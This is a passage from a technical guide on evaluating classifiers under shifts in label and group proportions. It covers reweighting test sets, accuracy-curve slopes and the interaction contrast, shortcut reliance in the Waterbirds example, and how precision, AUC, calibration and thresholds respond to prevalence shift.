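The table closest to the original collection isn't necessarily realistic. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, recommend raking when only the marginal totals of a population are available or when cells are small, but note that it doesn't account for how the variables interact in the population. An evaluator who knows the full table for the place where the classifier will be used should use it directly in the weight formula.

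Empty cells can prevent raking from converging. If the collection had no negative book reviews, all 500 negative reviews would have to be of electronics, but the target has only 400 electronics reviews. The algorithm would alternate forever between too many electronics reviews and too few negative ones. A program that limits the number of rounds would still return weights, so the evaluator should check both marginals before using the weights. Some analysts put a small number such as 0.5 into empty cells so that the algorithm converges, but the evaluator still has no examples for measuring accuracy in those cells.

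### Choosing a grid of targets

When only one proportion varies, evenly spaced values are enough. The artificial prevalence protocol usually uses 11 values from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, or 21 values in steps of five. González and colleagues also varied the proportion in the training set and, with repeated draws, tested each quantification method on 60,500 samples.

Grids over whole tables grow quickly. If each of K shares moves in steps of 1/m and they sum to one, the number of combinations is

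(m + K − 1)! / [m! × (K − 1)!]

Steps of 10% give 11 combinations for two classes and 66 for three. Steps of 5% give 1,771 for four classes, as Moreo and colleagues report, and 53,130 for the six cells of the review table. Bunse and colleagues had telescope recordings in 12 energy classes, for which 5% steps would give almost 85 million combinations.

They instead drew 5,000 random mixtures, with every possible mixture equally likely. One way to do this is to pick K − 1 random points between 0 and 1, sort them together with 0 and 1, and use the K gaps between neighbouring points as the shares. Picking K random numbers and dividing each by their sum produces too many mixtures with nearly equal shares.

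Random mixtures are of limited use for testing a fixed classifier. Each of the K cells has an average share of 1/K over all the mixtures, so the average accuracy is the unweighted mean of the cell accuracies, which can be calculated without sampling. For the made-up bird classifier, it is 84.8%. All the proportions also change at once, so the results don't form a curve against any one of them. Random mixtures are more useful for comparing procedures that adapt to the batch.

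Critics say the artificial prevalence protocol produces implausible mixtures. Bunse and colleagues give an example in which 47% of book reviews have two stars, 47% have four, and 2% have each of the other ratings. The protocol is as likely to produce this mixture as any other. They therefore keep only the smoothest samples, those in which neighbouring ratings have similar shares. For Amazon book reviews they kept the smoothest half, because its average smoothness was closest to that of the reviews of individual books. The shifts were still unrealistically large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance from the training proportions averaged 0.28 in these samples, compared with 0.14 for real books. Bunse and colleagues wanted large shifts to make the test demanding. This selection also requires labels with a natural order, which bird types don't have.

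The alternative is the natural prevalence protocol, which keeps each dataset's original proportions. Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, argue that it is too weak for comparing quantification methods. An earlier comparison by Gao and Sebastiani had used 11 collections of tweets, which gave only 11 tests because each test of a quantifier needs a whole set of tweets. Moreo and Sebastiani repeated it with artificial proportions and 5,775 times as many experiments, and got very different results. Natural samples can also be too easy. One study divided a year of news stories into 52 weeks and 99 topics, which made 5,148 test sets, but most had hardly shifted, so a trivial method that always reports the training proportions could do well.

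Moreo and Sebastiani defend artificial proportions on the grounds that such proportions favour no method when nobody knows how the proportions will change. This is reasonable for a general comparison of methods, but an evaluator testing a classifier for one hospital usually knows something about the proportions, for instance that a disease affects between 2% and 15% of patients. The evaluator can still plot a curve from 0% to 100%, as long as the plausible range is marked on it. An average over the whole curve would be misleading, because most of it would come from proportions that will never occur at the hospital.

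### Faults in the data

When patients have several scans each, sixty scans in a rare cell may come from only five patients. Weighting those scans up also amplifies the peculiarities of those five people, and a random subsample of the scans may still include all five. The evaluator should keep or drop all of a patient's scans together, and make sure that nobody appears in both the training and the test data. Landeiro and Culotta avoided the problem in their Twitter data by combining up to 3,200 tweets from each user into a single record.

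**Wrong or predicted groups.** Errors in the recorded group move examples into the wrong cell, which distorts rare cells most. Suppose a test set has the Waterbirds training counts, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, and 10% of the backgrounds are recorded wrongly at random. The cell for waterbirds on land would then contain about 50 images that show land and 106 that show water. The made-up classifier's accuracy in that cell would appear to be 85% when it is really 65%.

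Balancing the true backgrounds beforehand reduces the effect of these errors. In the released Waterbirds test set, they would raise the measured accuracy only to 68%. They would also make the shift smaller than the evaluator thinks. A recorded covariance of 0.10 would correspond to a true covariance of 0.08, so the accuracy curve would be a fifth flatter than it should be and the classifier would look less dependent on the background than it is.

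Predicted groups cause the same problem. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted gender from tweets and got about a fifth of the users wrong, the measured correlation between city and gender differed from the true one by up to 0.4. Keeping only confident predictions helped, but a threshold of 90% removed roughly half the training examples. They did better by estimating the true correlation from the predictor's error rate and then changing predicted genders until the data matched it, which reduced the difference to at most 0.1. They were correcting training data, and for a test set it is safer to check a sample of groups by hand in every cell, starting with the rarest. If the group errors within each label are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the evaluator can use the share of wrong groups in each cell to recover the true accuracies. But the two kinds of error may well be related, since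 a blurred photograph can hide both the bird and the background.

**Missing groups.** Leaving out examples with no recorded group is safe only if, within each cell, they are as easy to classify as the rest. Survey weighting similarly assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of responding doesn't depend on what their answer would be. Landeiro and Culotta inferred gender from first names in census data and removed users with ambiguous names, so their results describe users with clearly gendered names, who may write differently from the others.

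Some cells are too small to weight up. The reweighting in the previous section raised waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 24.3% of the Waterbirds training mixture. Each of the 56 such images would count about 21 times, and one more mistake among them would lower overall accuracy by 0.43 points. Large weights like these reduce the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision.

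Survey software often caps such weights, but here a cap changes the mixture being tested. With a maximum weight of 10, waterbirds on land would make up 13.4% of the mixture instead of 24.3%, and all waterbirds together would make up 43% instead of 50%. An evaluator who caps the weights should recalculate the table and report the accuracy for the new mixture. It is usually clearer to end the curve earlier, merge small cells or collect more examples.

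**Tuning on the test data.** All the shifted test sets reuse the same examples, so adjusting a decision threshold on one of them also tunes it on the others. Drawing a new random subsample doesn't help, because its images come from the same pool. Bunse and colleagues separate the training data, a validation pool and a test pool before drawing any samples. Moreo and colleagues set aside 40% of the training data, tune on shifted samples drawn from that part, and then retrain on all the training data with the chosen settings. Developers should also choose the target tables before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, they can try several rules for the dependence and publish the one that gives the flattest curve.

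## Reading the accuracy curve

When a fixed classifier has two labels and two groups, every accuracy curve can be calculated from the same four cell accuracies, one for each combination of label and group. From the short formula that connects them to the curve, we can work out how steep each curve is and why some curves bend. We can also see that a classifier can ignore the birds altogether and still produce a flat curve at 90%.

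### The formula

In the formulas below, the first digit stands for the bird (1 for waterbird, 0 for landbird) and the second for the background (1 for water, 0 for land). So a10 is the accuracy on waterbirds on land. As before, p is the share of waterbirds, r the share of water backgrounds, c the covariance, and q11 = pr + c the share of waterbirds on water. Weighting each cell accuracy by the cell's share of the images gives

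A = q11 × a11 + (p − q11) × a10 + (r − q11) × a01 + (1 − p − r + q11) × a00

Collecting the terms in p, r and q11 turns this into

A = a00 + p(a10 − a00) + r(a01 − a00) + (pr + c)I, where I = a11 − a10 − a01 + a00

I is the **interaction contrast**, the sum of the accuracies in the two matching cells minus the sum in the two mismatching ones.

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) starts from the same kind of weighted average. Its running example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the group. If the model's average loss is the same for men and women among the sick, and also among the healthy, then changing the ratio of men to women among the sick or among the healthy does not change its overall loss.

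The example in this section is a second made-up bird classifier. It matches the first one except on landbirds on water, where it gets 75% right instead of 80%. Its cell accuracies are a11 = 0.95, a10 = 0.65, a01 = 0.75 and a00 = 0.99, so I is 0.54 and

A = 0.99 − 0.34p − 0.24r + 0.54(pr + c)

On the released Waterbirds test set, this gives 85.4%.

### What the slopes measure

The table gives the slope of the accuracy curve when one quantity changes and the other two stay fixed. The third column is the same slope written as differences between cell accuracies.

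| What moves | Slope | As gaps between cells | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label marginal p | (a10 − a00) + rI | (1 − r)(a10 − a00) + r(a11 − a01) | −0.07 at r = 0.5 |
| Group marginal r | (a01 − a00) + pI | (1 − p)(a01 − a00) + p(a11 − a10) | −0.12 at p = 0.22, +0.03 at p = 0.5 |
| Covariance c | I | (a11 − a10) + (a00 − a01) | 0.54 |

The slope in p is the accuracy on waterbirds minus the accuracy on landbirds, calculated for each background and averaged using the backgrounds' shares as weights. A slope of −0.07 means that raising the share of waterbirds by ten percentage points lowers accuracy by 0.7 points.

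The slope in r is the gap between the groups, averaged over the two kinds of bird. In the example, a water background lowers accuracy on landbirds by 24 points and raises it on waterbirds by 30. When label and background are independent and 22% of the birds are waterbirds, the loss on landbirds outweighs the gain on waterbirds. The slope is −0.12, so accuracy falls as water backgrounds become more common. When half the birds are waterbirds, the slope is +0.03 and accuracy rises slightly. At 44% waterbirds the two effects cancel and the curve is flat, even though the background changes accuracy by at least 24 points for both kinds of bird.

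The slope in c is the gain when the group agrees with the label. It is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on the marginals. With half waterbirds and half water backgrounds, c can range from −0.25 to 0.25, and accuracy rises from 70% to 97%. With the marginals of the released test set, c can only range from −0.111 to 0.111, and accuracy rises from 79.5% to 91.4%. The second curve covers less than half the range of the first, but both have the same slope. So when two test sets have different marginals, it is fairer to compare their slopes than their highest and lowest accuracies.

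With only two labels, I also measures how much more often the classifier predicts "waterbird" when the background is water, summed over the two kinds of bird. The example classifier predicts "waterbird" for 95% of waterbirds on water and 65% of those on land, a difference of 30 points. It makes the same prediction for 25% of landbirds on water and 1% of those on land, a difference of 24 points. I is the sum of these differences, 0.54 out of a maximum of 2.

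### A classifier that never looks at the bird

The three slopes do not isolate the classifier's sensitivity to each feature, so the label curve can't be taken as a measure of how much it uses the bird, or the group curve of how much it uses the background. A classifier that uses only the background is a counterexample. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) describes one that tells cows from camels. Cows usually stand on grass and camels in deserts, so a program that only detects grass can be highly accurate until the backgrounds change.

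The equivalent for birds answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets every matching image right and every mismatching image wrong, so a11 and a00 are 1, a10 and a01 are 0, and I is 2. Its accuracy is

A = 1 − p − r + 2(pr + c)

When half the backgrounds are water, accuracy is A = 0.5 + 2c and doesn't depend on p, the share of waterbirds. If c is 0.20, accuracy is 90% for any p from 40% to 60%, the range possible with these values. Raising p adds waterbirds on land and removes equally many landbirds on water. The classifier gets both kinds of image wrong, and together they always make up 10% of the test set.

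How this classifier's label curve looks depends on the rule for the dependence:

| Share of waterbirds | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant covariance (0.20) | impossible | 90% | 90% | 90% | impossible |
| Constant odds ratio (81) | 69% | 86% | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| Independence | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who saw only the first row might call the classifier robust. The last row would at least give reason for suspicion, because 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The group curve doesn't reveal the problem either when half the birds are waterbirds, because it is also flat. Changing the dependence does reveal the problem, because with both marginals at 50%, accuracy rises from 0% when every bird is on the wrong background to 100% when every bird is on the right one.

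A perfect bird classifier that ignores the background also has a flat label curve, at 100%. The curve's slope can't distinguish it from the background reader because changing the proportions doesn't change the images' features. The slopes in p and r measure differences in accuracy, and those differences can be zero whichever feature the classifier uses.

Real classifiers can behave much like the background reader. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes classifiers that scored about 50% on average over the four cells and almost 0% in the worst cell. It attributes these scores to nearly perfect accuracy in the common cells and complete failure in the rare ones. The developers had tuned the classifiers for accuracy on validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data. The average and worst-cell scores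 alone would also fit a classifier that answers "waterbird" for every image, which gets 100% in both waterbird cells and 0% in both landbird cells. The interaction contrast is 0 for that classifier and 2 for the background reader, so it distinguishes the two.

A flat dependence curve is better evidence than a flat label curve that a classifier ignores the shortcut, but neither proves it. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) call a model risk invariant if its average loss stays the same when the proportions of the groups within each label change but the proportion of each label does not. Under their assumptions about how the data arise, every model that ignores the shortcut is risk invariant, so they recommend testing for risk invariance. However, a risk-invariant model may still use the shortcut. For example, a background could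 help a classifier on some waterbirds and mislead it on an equal number of others, which would leave the cell accuracy unchanged.

Their test is also stricter than varying c alone, because it varies the group marginal as well. Consider a classifier that gets 99% of landbirds and 85% of waterbirds right on land, and 89% and 75% on water. Its interaction contrast is 0 and its dependence curve is flat, but it isn't invariant in their sense because its accuracy falls as water backgrounds become more common. Testing for invariance therefore requires checking that accuracy within each label is the same on both backgrounds, not only that I is zero.

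### Difficulty and reliance

A sloping group curve doesn't show that a classifier uses the group. For instance, glare on water could hide a bird's markings and make every classifier less accurate there. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined the best possible predictors under several causal assumptions about how groups differ, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Optimal prediction didn't guarantee equal performance across groups under any of these assumptions. Even the best model a hospital could build from the available measurements could be less accurate for one group of patients, if their outcomes are harder to predict from those measurements.

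The mix of labels can also affect the size of a group gap. At the Waterbirds training proportions, the example classifier gets 98% of images with land backgrounds right and 92% of those with water, a gap of about six points. But 85% of the water images show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of the land images. If waterbirds made up 23% of the images on each background, the gap would be more than eleven points, which is the slope of the group curve at that value of p. The raw gap is smaller because the classifier does well on waterbirds on water, which make up most of the water images.

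Pfohl and colleagues propose a more general comparison. They reweight the whole population so that a chosen variable (the label, the model's score or the inputs) has the same distribution as in one group, then compare accuracy on the reweighted population with accuracy on that group. In US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income above $50,000 than for predicting public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead when the model is badly fitted, because it can pass the same check as the best possible model. Controlling for the mix of labels therefore removes one explanation for a gap between groups, but the gap could still come from differences in difficulty or from poor training.

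The interaction contrast is stronger evidence of a shortcut. If water backgrounds lower accuracy by the same number of points for both kinds of bird, the loss cancels out of I. But difficulty rarely lowers both accuracies by the same number of points. Suppose all the land photographs are blurred, and the blur divides the odds of a correct answer by five for both kinds of bird. If accuracy on water is 99% for landbirds and 90% for waterbirds, accuracy on land is 95.2% and 64.3% respectively. I is then 0.22, even though the classifier doesn't use the background and is only less accurate on blurred photographs.

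It therefore helps to look at the two parts of I separately. In the blurred collection, water backgrounds raise accuracy for both kinds of bird. A classifier that takes water as a sign of waterbirds should instead do better on waterbirds and worse on landbirds when the background is water. The example classifier does this, gaining 30 points on waterbirds and losing 24 on landbirds.

Even this pattern doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background. In ordinary photographs, waterbirds on a lake may be in full view, while those on land are half hidden in grass. Landbirds flying over water may look small and distant. A classifier that saw only the bird, cut out of its background, would then also do best on the matching cells. Label and group interact in the same way in a medical example from Makar and D'Amour, where the signs of a heart condition in an electrocardiogram, a recording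 of the heart's electrical activity, look very different in children and adults. The Waterbirds dataset largely avoids the problem because its makers pasted the birds onto their backgrounds.

A more direct test changes the suspected feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines this test with a screening step that resembles one half of I. Its classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A word such as "never" is more common in contradictions, so a classifier may use it as a shortcut. The screening step takes examples that are not contradictions and checks whether the classifier answers "contradiction" more often when the word is present. For birds, this would mean comparing how often the classifier mistakes landbirds for waterbirds on water (25% in the example) and on land (1%).

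Ravuru and Srivastava treat a positive result as behavioural evidence only, since something else that accompanies the word could be responsible. They then had a language model remove each suspicious pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's predicted probability. Of ten patterns associated with a label in the training data, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older text models. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 with its label, but the edits confirmed it for neither model. On two sets of texts labelled by sentiment, they could test 13 word patterns and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing a pattern can't hold every other property of a text fixed.

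Inserting a feature into test examples can also show whether a classifier relies on it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) compares a classifier's accuracy on the same reviews with different actors' names in them. Some of the names had appeared mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews during training. When such names were in 1% of the training data, the classifier got every review wrong if the inserted name had appeared mostly in reviews of the opposite sentiment. Because the rest of each review stays the same, the difficulty of the review can't explain the result.

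A third option is to shuffle one variable, replacing its value in each case with the value from another random case, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling preserves the variable's marginal distribution but removes its connection to everything else. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, adapts this method from machine learning to study human decisions, such as when US Supreme Court justices interrupt lawyers.

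For Waterbirds, shuffling would mean pasting each bird onto the background of another random image. This leaves p and r unchanged and sets c to zero. If the birds of each kind look alike on both backgrounds, accuracy should fall by c × I, as in the reweighted test. For the example classifier at the training proportions, the fall would be just under nine points. A much smaller fall after shuffling would suggest that I mostly reflects another difference between the cells, such as the birds' poses. Evaluators who can edit the inputs can use this comparison to check the reweighted curve.

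### Why some curves bend

Accuracy is a weighted sum of the cell proportions, so the curve is straight whenever every cell proportion changes at a constant rate along the axis. The label curve is therefore straight under independence and under constant covariance. These two lines are parallel, and the vertical distance between them is c × I. If either curve bends for a classifier that classifies each input separately, the cause is probably an error in the weights or noise from random subsampling.

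Keeping the odds ratio constant makes the covariance change with p, which bends the curve. The table starts from the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, in which 70% of each kind of bird is on its matching background. It keeps water backgrounds at 50% of the photographs.

| Share of waterbirds | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, constant odds ratio | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
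| Accuracy, constant odds ratio | 88.1% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy, independence | 86.3% | 85.6% | 83.5% | 81.4% | 80.7% |

Under independence, accuracy falls in a straight line as waterbirds become more common, because the classifier is worse on them. Under a constant odds ratio, accuracy rises to a peak of 89.4% at about 36% waterbirds before it falls. It rises because the covariance grows over that range and the shortcut gives the right answer more often, even though the classifier is still worse on waterbirds. Reading the slope there as the gap between the classes would therefore give the wrong sign. Subtracting c × I from each point recovers the straight line. The bent curve is still the right forecast if the odds ratio will stay constant, but it combines the effect of the class proportions with that of the covariance.

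A bend can also come from the choice of axis. Ding and colleagues use a ratio α, which here is the share of waterbirds among water images divided by their share among land images. With both marginals at 50%, the example classifier's accuracy rises 13.5 points between α = 0 and α = 1, and 11 points between α = 1 and α = 10. The same accuracies lie on a straight line when plotted against c, but the curve flattens when they are plotted against α, which can make it look as if the classifier has stopped benefiting from the shortcut.

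Some curves bend because the classifier changes along them. A method that adapts to each test batch has different cell accuracies at each point, which can produce a U-shape. Cell accuracies can also change from point to point when the horizontal axis is the training mixture. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, keep four test groups equal in size and increase the share of the two majority groups in the training data. Their model is TabPFN, which classifies rows of a table using labelled examples supplied as context. When the majority groups reach 90% of the training data, average accuracy over the groups is about 66% and accuracy in the worst group is about 31%. Each point belongs to a different fitted predictor, so the formula can't relate one point to another, and a slope in such a plot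 reflects what the model learned from each mixture.

### When two curves cross

Suppose a developer trains a third classifier to depend less on the background. It correctly classifies 93% of landbirds on land, 89% of landbirds on water, 83% of waterbirds on land and 87% of waterbirds on water, so its interaction contrast is 0.08. With both marginals at 50%, it compares with the example classifier as follows.

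| Covariance c | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example classifier (I = 0.54) | 70.0% | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| Less dependent classifier (I = 0.08) | 86.0% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

The lines cross where c equals their difference at c = 0 divided by the difference between their slopes. Here that is 0.045 / 0.46, or about 0.098, where roughly 70% of birds are on their matching background. The example classifier is more accurate above this value, because its shortcut is right often enough, and the other classifier is more accurate below it. A validation set with a strong dependence, such as one with the training proportions, would therefore favour the classifier that relies more on the shortcut.

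Neither classifier is better in general, so the evaluator has to know something about the mixture in use to choose between them. The covariance at which the curves cross also depends on the marginals. With the marginals of the released test set, the crossing moves to about 0.092, which is close to the largest covariance possible, so the less dependent classifier would be more accurate on almost any mixture with those marginals.

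One classifier is at least as accurate as another on every mixture only if it is at least as accurate in every cell. The first made-up classifier meets this condition against the second. With both marginals at 50%, it leads by 2.5 points when every bird is on the wrong background, and the lead falls to zero when there are no landbirds on water. If each of two classifiers is better in some cell, each is more accurate on some mixture, but their lines may not cross over the range of mixtures the evaluator has plotted.

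The same reasoning applies to ROC graphs, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* concludes that one classifier is better outright only if it dominates over the whole graph. Cost curves are a closer match, because they show a classifier with a fixed decision threshold as a straight line. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain the version that plots loss against the relative cost of the two kinds of error. The line's height at one end depends only on the positive cases the classifier misses, and at the other end only on its false positives. Similarly, the label curve under independence runs from the accuracy on landbirds to the accuracy on waterbirds.

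Where several cost lines cross, the lowest line at each point is the best available choice, and these lowest segments form the lower envelope. The equivalent for accuracy is the upper envelope. Millard and colleagues note that the lower envelope is likely to be optimistic, because it assumes that the user picks the best threshold at every cost. An upper envelope of accuracy curves has the same weakness, because a user could achieve it only by knowing the current mixture and switching classifiers whenever the mixture passed a point where a different curve became the highest.

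### What the plot adds to four numbers

For a fixed classifier with two labels and two groups, the curves contain no information beyond the four cell accuracies. A straight curve is determined by its height and slope, even if it is plotted at 21 points. If the label, group and dependence curves all pass through one common mixture, they provide one height and three slopes, which are just enough to recover the four cell accuracies. In the example, where the common mixture has both marginals at 50% and c at 0, the height is 83.5% and the label, group and dependence slopes are −0.07, +0.03 and 0.54. Subtracting rI from the slope in p gives a10 − a00 = −0.34, and the other cells can be recovered similarly.

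Classifiers with different cell accuracies can have the same curve. When both marginals are 50%, the example classifier has the same dependence curve as one with accuracies of 97% for landbirds on land, 73% for landbirds on water, 67% for waterbirds on land and 97% for waterbirds on water. The two classifiers differ by up to two points in each cell. A report on a classifier should therefore list the four cell accuracies and the number of examples in each cell, whether or not it includes a plot. Plotting more points on the curve adds no evidence, because they all reuse the same answers from the classifier.

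Plotting is still useful because it shows how much the differences between cell accuracies matter for the decision. Even a large interaction contrast of 0.54 changes accuracy by at most about 1.1 points if the covariance in use stays within 0.02 of its present value. Marking the plausible range of covariances on the plot makes this easy to see, along with any crossing inside that range. The plot can also show where a classifier stops meeting a requirement. For the example classifier to be at least 85% accurate with both marginals at 50%, the covariance must be at least 0.028, which means about 56% of the birds must be on their matching background.

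## Choosing a score and putting error bars on it

The curves so far plot accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A clinic that orders a biopsy after every positive result may care more about precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a classifier reports and how often the label occurs. These scores respond differently to a change in the mixture, so a classifier can look stable on one curve but not on another.

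### How the scores respond

Let waterbirds be the positive class. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of waterbirds that the classifier labels "waterbird", and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of landbirds that it labels "waterbird". If p is the share of waterbirds,

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The table applies the scores to the example classifier from the previous section, which correctly labels 99% of landbirds on land, 75% of landbirds on water, 65% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The AUC column assumes that the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the four cells. The last column assumes that the classifier reports an 86% chance of a waterbird when it answers "waterbird" and a 19% chance otherwise. These probabilities are correct for the first mixture.

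| Mixture | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half waterbirds, half water, c = 0 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 0.923 | 0 |
| Waterbirds lowered to 10% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 40.6% | 0.923 | 22.0 points |
| Water backgrounds raised to 80% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% | 0.930 | 5.5 points |
| c raised to 0.20 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 96.4% | 0.989 | 10.7 points |
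| c lowered to −0.20 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 0.809 | 10.7 points |

When waterbirds become rare, accuracy rises but precision falls by more than half, because the classifier mislabels the same share of landbirds as before and there are now nine landbirds for every waterbird. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a more extreme constructed example. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, precision falls from 88.9% to 0.8% as positives fall from half the data to one example in a thousand, while balanced accuracy stays at 85%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) notes that the measured TPR and FPR are enough to predict precision at any class ratio, so an evaluator can calculate such changes without resampling.

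Calibration also depends on the label proportions. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a set that is half waterbirds, and it gives a photograph an 80% chance of showing a waterbird, or odds of 4 to 1. If waterbirds fall to 10% of the set, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the correct odds for the photograph become 4/9, a 31% chance.

A single correction of this kind works for every image when only the label proportions change, but a change in the dependence between label and background needs a different correction for each background. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on data where 90% of birds of each type appear on their matching background. If label and background become independent in the test set, the correct odds of a waterbird are divided by nine on water and multiplied by nine on land. Without correction, the classifier's probabilities for waterbirds are too high on water and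 too low on land, so their average can still match the overall share of waterbirds.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these effects on 30 medical image tasks. They tested each network on balanced data, then on subsamples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from its value on the balanced data by up to 18 points. The F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, differed by up to 46 points. Balanced accuracy and AUC gave reliable estimates throughout, as expected when only the label proportions change.

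### When AUC stays put

TPR is an average over the backgrounds, weighted by how often waterbirds appear on each, and FPR is the same kind of average for landbirds. Any score that depends only on these two rates therefore stays the same when the label proportions change but P(G|Y), the mix of groups within each label, is fixed. AUC also stays the same, because it depends only on the distribution of the classifier's scores within each label. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) calls the condition that these distributions stay fixed the weak prior probability shift assumption.

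When P(G|Y) changes, AUC usually changes as well. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) splits it into comparisons within and between groups. In the notation used here,

AUC = Σ P(g|waterbird) × P(h|landbird) × AUC(g,h), summed over all pairs of backgrounds g and h

where AUC(g,h) is the chance that a waterbird on background g outscores a landbird on background h. For the example classifier this chance is 0.950 when both birds are on water and 0.972 when both are on land. It is 0.998 for a waterbird on water against a landbird on land, but only 0.773 for a waterbird on land against a landbird on water. Lowering c gives more weight to this last comparison, which is why AUC falls to 0.809 in the table.

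The rule for the dependence affects AUC as well as accuracy. Suppose 70% of each kind of bird is on its matching background, so AUC is 0.962, and the evaluator lowers waterbirds from 50% to 20%. Class weights preserve P(G|Y), so AUC stays at 0.962 even though waterbirds are rarer. Keeping the share of water backgrounds at 50% changes P(G|Y), which moves AUC to 0.959 with a constant odds ratio, 0.980 with a constant covariance and 0.923 under independence.

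Separate AUCs for each group can't replace the overall AUC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a model can rank well inside every subgroup and still have a poor overall AUC if its scores are inconsistent between subgroups. Similarly, according to *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), a model that leads another within every group may not lead overall once the mix changes. Rescaling the scores separately in each group can also change the overall ranking without changing any within-group AUC.

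### The decision threshold

A stable AUC doesn't guarantee stable decisions, because decisions also depend on the score threshold above which the classifier predicts "waterbird". Lowering the threshold makes the classifier more accurate on waterbirds and less accurate on landbirds. This tilts the label curve even though the model and its scores haven't changed. The table shows the example classifier at three thresholds, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The label slopes are for test sets in which half the backgrounds are water.

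| Threshold | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Label slope | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 95.0% | −0.07 | 0.54 |
| Lowered by 0.145 | 98.5% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 96.3% | −0.01 | 0.54 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 96.6% | 56.9% | 81.2% | 98.4% | +0.13 | 0.57 |

The smaller change almost flattens the label curve and raises the lowest cell accuracy by five points. The interaction contrast I barely changes, so the classifier depends on the background as much as before. However, the contrast can also depend on the threshold. It is zero at an extreme threshold, because the classifier then gives every image the same answer.

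Real classifiers can gain much more from a better threshold. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2025) multiplied one class's score by a constant after training. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold. They chose the constant on a validation set with recorded groups and applied it unchanged to the test set. They averaged results over three training runs on each of four datasets.

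| Dataset | Lowest cell accuracy, standard training | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 34.5% | 35.7% |

The CelebA result means the network's scores separated the hair colours fairly well in its worst cell, but the default threshold was badly placed for that cell. On the same dataset, giving the rare class more weight during training raised the lowest cell accuracy to 70.6%. After scaling, that method reached 82.7%, no better than standard training, so its whole advantage on this measure could have come from where it put the threshold.

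After scaling, Group DRO, the training method of Sagawa and colleagues that targets the worst cell, still led with 89.7% on CelebA and 89.1% on Waterbirds. This remaining lead is better evidence that the method learned something different.

The gain in the worst cell also comes with a loss in average accuracy. In Seo and Han's appendix, whose figures differ slightly from the main table, a CelebA classifier scored 82.1% in the worst cell and 92.2% on average when they tuned the constant for the worst cell, and 45.0% and 95.8% when they tuned it for average accuracy. They acknowledge that scaling doesn't remove the bias from what a network has learned, and suggest that existing training methods may not either.

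Yang and colleagues found a related trade-off in their benchmark, where models with higher accuracy in the worst cell tended to have lower precision for the worst class. A lower threshold for the rare class would produce this pattern, but differences in training could too.

Choosing each model's threshold by the same rule, on separate validation data, is therefore the fairest way to compare their curves. A comparison at one fixed threshold, as in the chest X-ray results in the next section, mixes differences in what the models learned with differences in threshold. The validation set also has to be large enough. With 1% of the CelebA validation images, about 200, Seo and Han still averaged 79.2% in the worst cell, but the standard deviation between runs was 10.3 points.

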